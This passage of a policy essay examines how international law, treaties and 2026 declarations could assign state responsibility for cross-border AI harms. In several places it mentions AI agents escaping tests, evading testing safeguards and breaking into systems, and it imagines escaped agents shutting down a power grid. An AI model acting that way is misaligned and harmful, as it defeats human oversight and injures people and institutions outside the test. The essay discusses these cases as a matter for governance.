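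It can even be unclear which state has the duty. The commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place. If a Californian company tested its agents on computers in Norway, Norway might be responsible for preventing the harm, even if everyone who could stop the test was in San Francisco.

### How much care is enough

States were already disputing the standard of care in 1872, when an arbitration tribunal considered warships, including the *Alabama*, that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The United States argued for care in proportion to the danger and to the state's power. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and objected that Britain had overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. That reasoning might now be used against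 the American government, because of the gap in federal law on reporting escaped AI agents.

The commission likewise expects more care as the danger increases, and more from a rich state than from a poor one. States must also keep up with new technology. The commission's articles require a state to authorise dangerous activities in advance, after assessing the risk. For AI, that could mean requiring a company to get a licence before it tests how well its models carry out cyberattacks.

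However, states never turned the articles into a treaty, so the articles bind states only where they reflect customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. Prior licensing of AI tests is not yet such a rule. A companion set of principles on compensation is no more binding. According to a United Nations background note, the commission put lawful but harmful activities on its agenda in 1978 and finished work on them in 2006.

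The most useful precedent for AI may be the 1986 fire at a chemical warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz, which poisoned the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough, and so accepted responsibility for failing to control a private company. But regulators knew a good deal about storing chemicals safely, and there are no comparable accepted practices for containing AI agents. A state could probably show that it had made a reasonable effort if it required outside checks on dangerous tests, but this would be much harder if it had no rules for such tests.

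### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reach a similar conclusion using different law. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. States adopted an influential version for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now covers dangerous technologies too. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. They conclude that states must regulate AI now because it might cause human extinction and experts disagree about how likely that is.

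This approach does not require physical consequences or a precise estimate of the risk. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2011 opinion by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which found that due diligence applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead.

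The second example is weaker than it looks, since the committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. The status of the precautionary principle is also uncertain. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule, and some scholars would confine it to the environment.

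The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the principle as paralysing, because regulation carries risks too: strict rules on AI might delay a useful medical tool. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer for extinction, but the narrower argument offers little to someone like Anna, whose injury was serious but not catastrophic. Druzin and colleagues also do not specify what form regulation should take, so a government could accept the duty and still dispute almost every measure that others demanded.

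### Finding a court

Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints, while other states may struggle to find a tribunal with jurisdiction. But these bodies have little power over the two countries that host most of the leading AI developers. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but does not let individuals complain to the treaty's committee, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Cross-border claims can also fail in Europe. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

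The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given general consent. Canada agreed to the Trail Smelter arbitration, and Albania accepted the court's jurisdiction in the dispute over the mines. Even then, Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s.

An article in Just Security describes international law's enforcement mechanisms as "notoriously scarce", but argues that agreed rules still give states and companies a baseline for responsible behaviour. Australia, for example, could use the no-harm rule in negotiations with Washington, where a claim of legal right carries more weight than a request for a favour. The argument that states already have a duty therefore has some practical use without a court, especially for sudden, dangerous accidents during testing. It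 is much weaker for fraud and for the slow effects of chatbots.

### What the climate opinion adds

AI harm may also result from failures in several states. The ICJ considered a similar problem in July 2025, when it unanimously advised that states must act with due diligence to protect the climate from greenhouse gases. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, emphasises that this customary duty binds all states, including the United States after it leaves the Paris climate agreement. States must regulate private companies, and must take more care when harm is more likely or more serious. The duty still applies when harm has many small causes, because even an activity that is "insignificant in isolation" can contribute to significant harm.

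The court also separated breach of the duty from proof of damage. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* explains that an injured state has to prove causation to obtain reparation, but not to establish that another state is responsible. A government that fails to regulate emissions can therefore be in breach even if nobody can connect its failure to a particular flood.

The court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" for reparation, according to the American Society of International Law. It accepted that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible to prove. It separated the question of whether climate change caused an event or trend from the question of how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states.

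If a country claimed that foreign chatbots had increased psychotic illness among its people, proving it would be harder than connecting emissions to warming. Dividing responsibility among states might be easier, because most leading chatbots come from two countries, while every country emits greenhouse gases. The claimant would still have to show how much of the increase regulation would have prevented. If American chatbots caused 100 extra cases and proper rules would have prevented 30, the American government's failure to regulate caused only those 30.

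The opinion is not binding, and the court had climate treaties and decades of environmental law to draw on, which have no equivalent for AI. Its most practical lesson may be that the General Assembly can ask the court for advice by a vote, without the consent of every state concerned. Law students began the campaign for the climate request, and Vanuatu took it up. The court answered almost 28 months after the Assembly's vote. At the same pace, a request about AI in December 2026 might produce an answer in spring 2029.

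### One treaty

States have also made new agreements about AI, but only one, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is a broad, legally binding treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess its risks and make remedies available to people whose rights it violates.

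These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each state can choose how to deal with private companies. The convention excludes national defence. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention could therefore cover agents that break into a foreign health agency during a test, if the company's home state has joined.

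The convention has no court, and its members report to one another at a regular conference. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. China has not signed. The United States signed in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind it to these duties.

### Shared evidence

The UN's main contribution so far is a scientific panel and an annual meeting, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two from any country, who summarise the evidence without prescribing policies. Governments and others can discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both the panel and the Dialogue cover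 only non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test models. It began in 2024 with AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU. The United States was a founding member, but China was not. The members develop testing methods and run joint exercises, such as checking whether a model behaves as safely in one language as in another. They cannot make a company submit a model for testing or stop it from releasing one.

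### Two declarations in autumn 2026

In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The text refers to AI systems that have recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches dangerous capabilities. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. By November, support had reportedly grown to 30 countries and the EU.

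The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists 18 signatories: nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list.

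The promises vary in strength. Developers "commit" to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That commitment covers the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, which some reporting laws may exempt. Governments only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that safeguards will be removed from open-weight models. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

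The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or supervisory body. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. As a result, the most relevant promises about American tests come from American companies, and no government has committed to enforcing them.

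The major powers' positions have shifted since the Paris summit in February 2025. China supported that summit's statement, while Britain and the United States declined to sign it (DW, 2025). Vice President JD Vance warned there against "excessive regulation". Britain signed the new declaration, but China did not.

| Agreement | Members | United States | China | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
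| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify; others have only signed | Signed in 2024 | Not signed | Reports to a conference of members |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Founding member | Not a founding member | None |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission's president at first; reportedly 30 and the EU by November | Not an original signatory | Not an original signatory | None |
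| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Not signed | Not signed | None |

### Which harms the agreements could reach

The agreements are best matched to sudden accidents and dangerous misuse, the kinds of harm that most alarmed governments in 2026.

| Kind of harm | Example | Agreements that could help | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and accidental | An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign agency | Paris Declaration, through shutdown mechanisms and early warnings; Call for Control, through testing | The American government has not joined either |
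| Fast and deliberate | Criminals use a model for a large cyberattack | Network of AI institutes, by testing for dangerous abilities | Nobody can withdraw published weights |
| Slow and accidental | Chatbots harm some users' mental health | UN panel, by pooling evidence; Council of Europe convention, through remedies | States can choose how to regulate private companies |
| Slow and deliberate | A government plants false claims in training data | Council of Europe convention, which protects democratic processes | The government responsible is unlikely to join |

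Some harms are not covered well by any of the agreements. The invoice fraud is deliberate, but each theft is too small to concern the leaders who signed the Call for Control. Biased hiring software fits the Council of Europe convention better, because discrimination is central to human rights law. Unlike the nuclear liability conventions, none of the agreements provides compensation for victims. On liability, the Paris Declaration goes no further than recognizing that accountability needs to be clearer.

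### A new institution or linked national rules

A host state may have little reason to act alone, even if its rules would benefit the world. Suppose stricter testing would cost American companies $4 billion a year and prevent an average of $10 billion in damage worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States. The world would be $6 billion better off, but a government that counted only effects at home would reject the rules because they would cost the country $4 billion and save it $2.5 billion.

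The table shows each country's net gain, in billions of dollars a year, if China faces the same costs and benefits as the United States and each country would have suffered a quarter of the prevented damage. The American figure comes first.

| | China regulates | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| United States regulates | 1 / 1 | −1.5 / 2.5 |
| United States does not | 2.5 / −1.5 | 0 / 0 |

Both countries do better if both regulate than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other regulates. This is the best argument for an institution with powers of verification, because neither country would keep an agreement to regulate without some way of checking on the other. Tran describes the same tension between geopolitical rivalry and the collective action that cross-border AI risks require. Verification, however, would require the two countries to let inspectors into laboratories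 they consider vital to their security. A body without these two countries could set standards and advise smaller ones, but it could not verify much.

Linked national rules need less agreement. Aviation usefully combines the two approaches. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards but cannot ground an aircraft. The United States checks whether other countries' regulators meet those standards, and restricts flights by airlines from countries whose regulators do not. The EU bans unsafe airlines from its airspace.

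Governments could treat AI companies similarly. They could agree on how to contain agents during tests, then require proof of compliance from any company that sells models in their markets. American and Chinese companies selling there would have to comply even if their own governments had not joined the agreement. But military projects and companies without foreign customers would escape such rules, and so would anyone who publishes weights anonymously. A large country might also retaliate against rules that it saw as an attack on its industry.

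Common standards would help under either arrangement. The International Law Commission treats accepted international standards as a reference point for deciding whether a state has taken suitable measures. Even a voluntary standard could therefore help specify what the duty of due diligence requires, which is now partly undefined. It seems sensible to begin with shared standards and market rules, and to keep negotiating for the verification that only the main host states can allow.

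### Whether governments need a crisis first

Chatham House, the British foreign policy think tank, has argued that governments may not agree on serious international rules for AI until there is a crisis. The response to Chernobyl offers some support for this. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted a treaty requiring prompt notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

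But the negotiators took much of the text from earlier work, including guidelines on exchanging such information that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985. The disaster created the political will to agree. A crisis does not always lead to quick or complete agreement, however. After COVID-19, states took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, which they did without the United States, and they left the sharing of pathogen samples for later negotiation.

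States have sometimes acted earlier. They signed a convention to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The convention did not require them to reduce the chemicals responsible. Binding limits came in 1987, when the danger was much harder to ignore.

One AI incident has already tested this argument on a small scale. The Call for Control appeared about two months after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on its systems, and the Paris Declaration came less than four months after the announcement. The incident was serious enough to produce statements but not enforceable duties. A worse one might produce such duties, but it might also make cooperation harder. For instance, if escaped agents shut down one nuclear power's electricity grid during a dispute with another, the country affected might mistake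 the accident for an attack.

Waiting is especially risky when the damage cannot be undone, such as when criminals copy a dangerous model's weights. Governments could prepare before a crisis, as the nuclear agency did, by drafting a duty to notify other states, naming contacts and agreeing on what evidence companies must preserve.

A crisis is also unlikely to force agreement on harms that build up slowly. Asbestos killed people for decades without producing a single event comparable to Chernobyl, and psychological harm from chatbots may not produce one either. States would have to agree on tolerance limits for such harms in advance.
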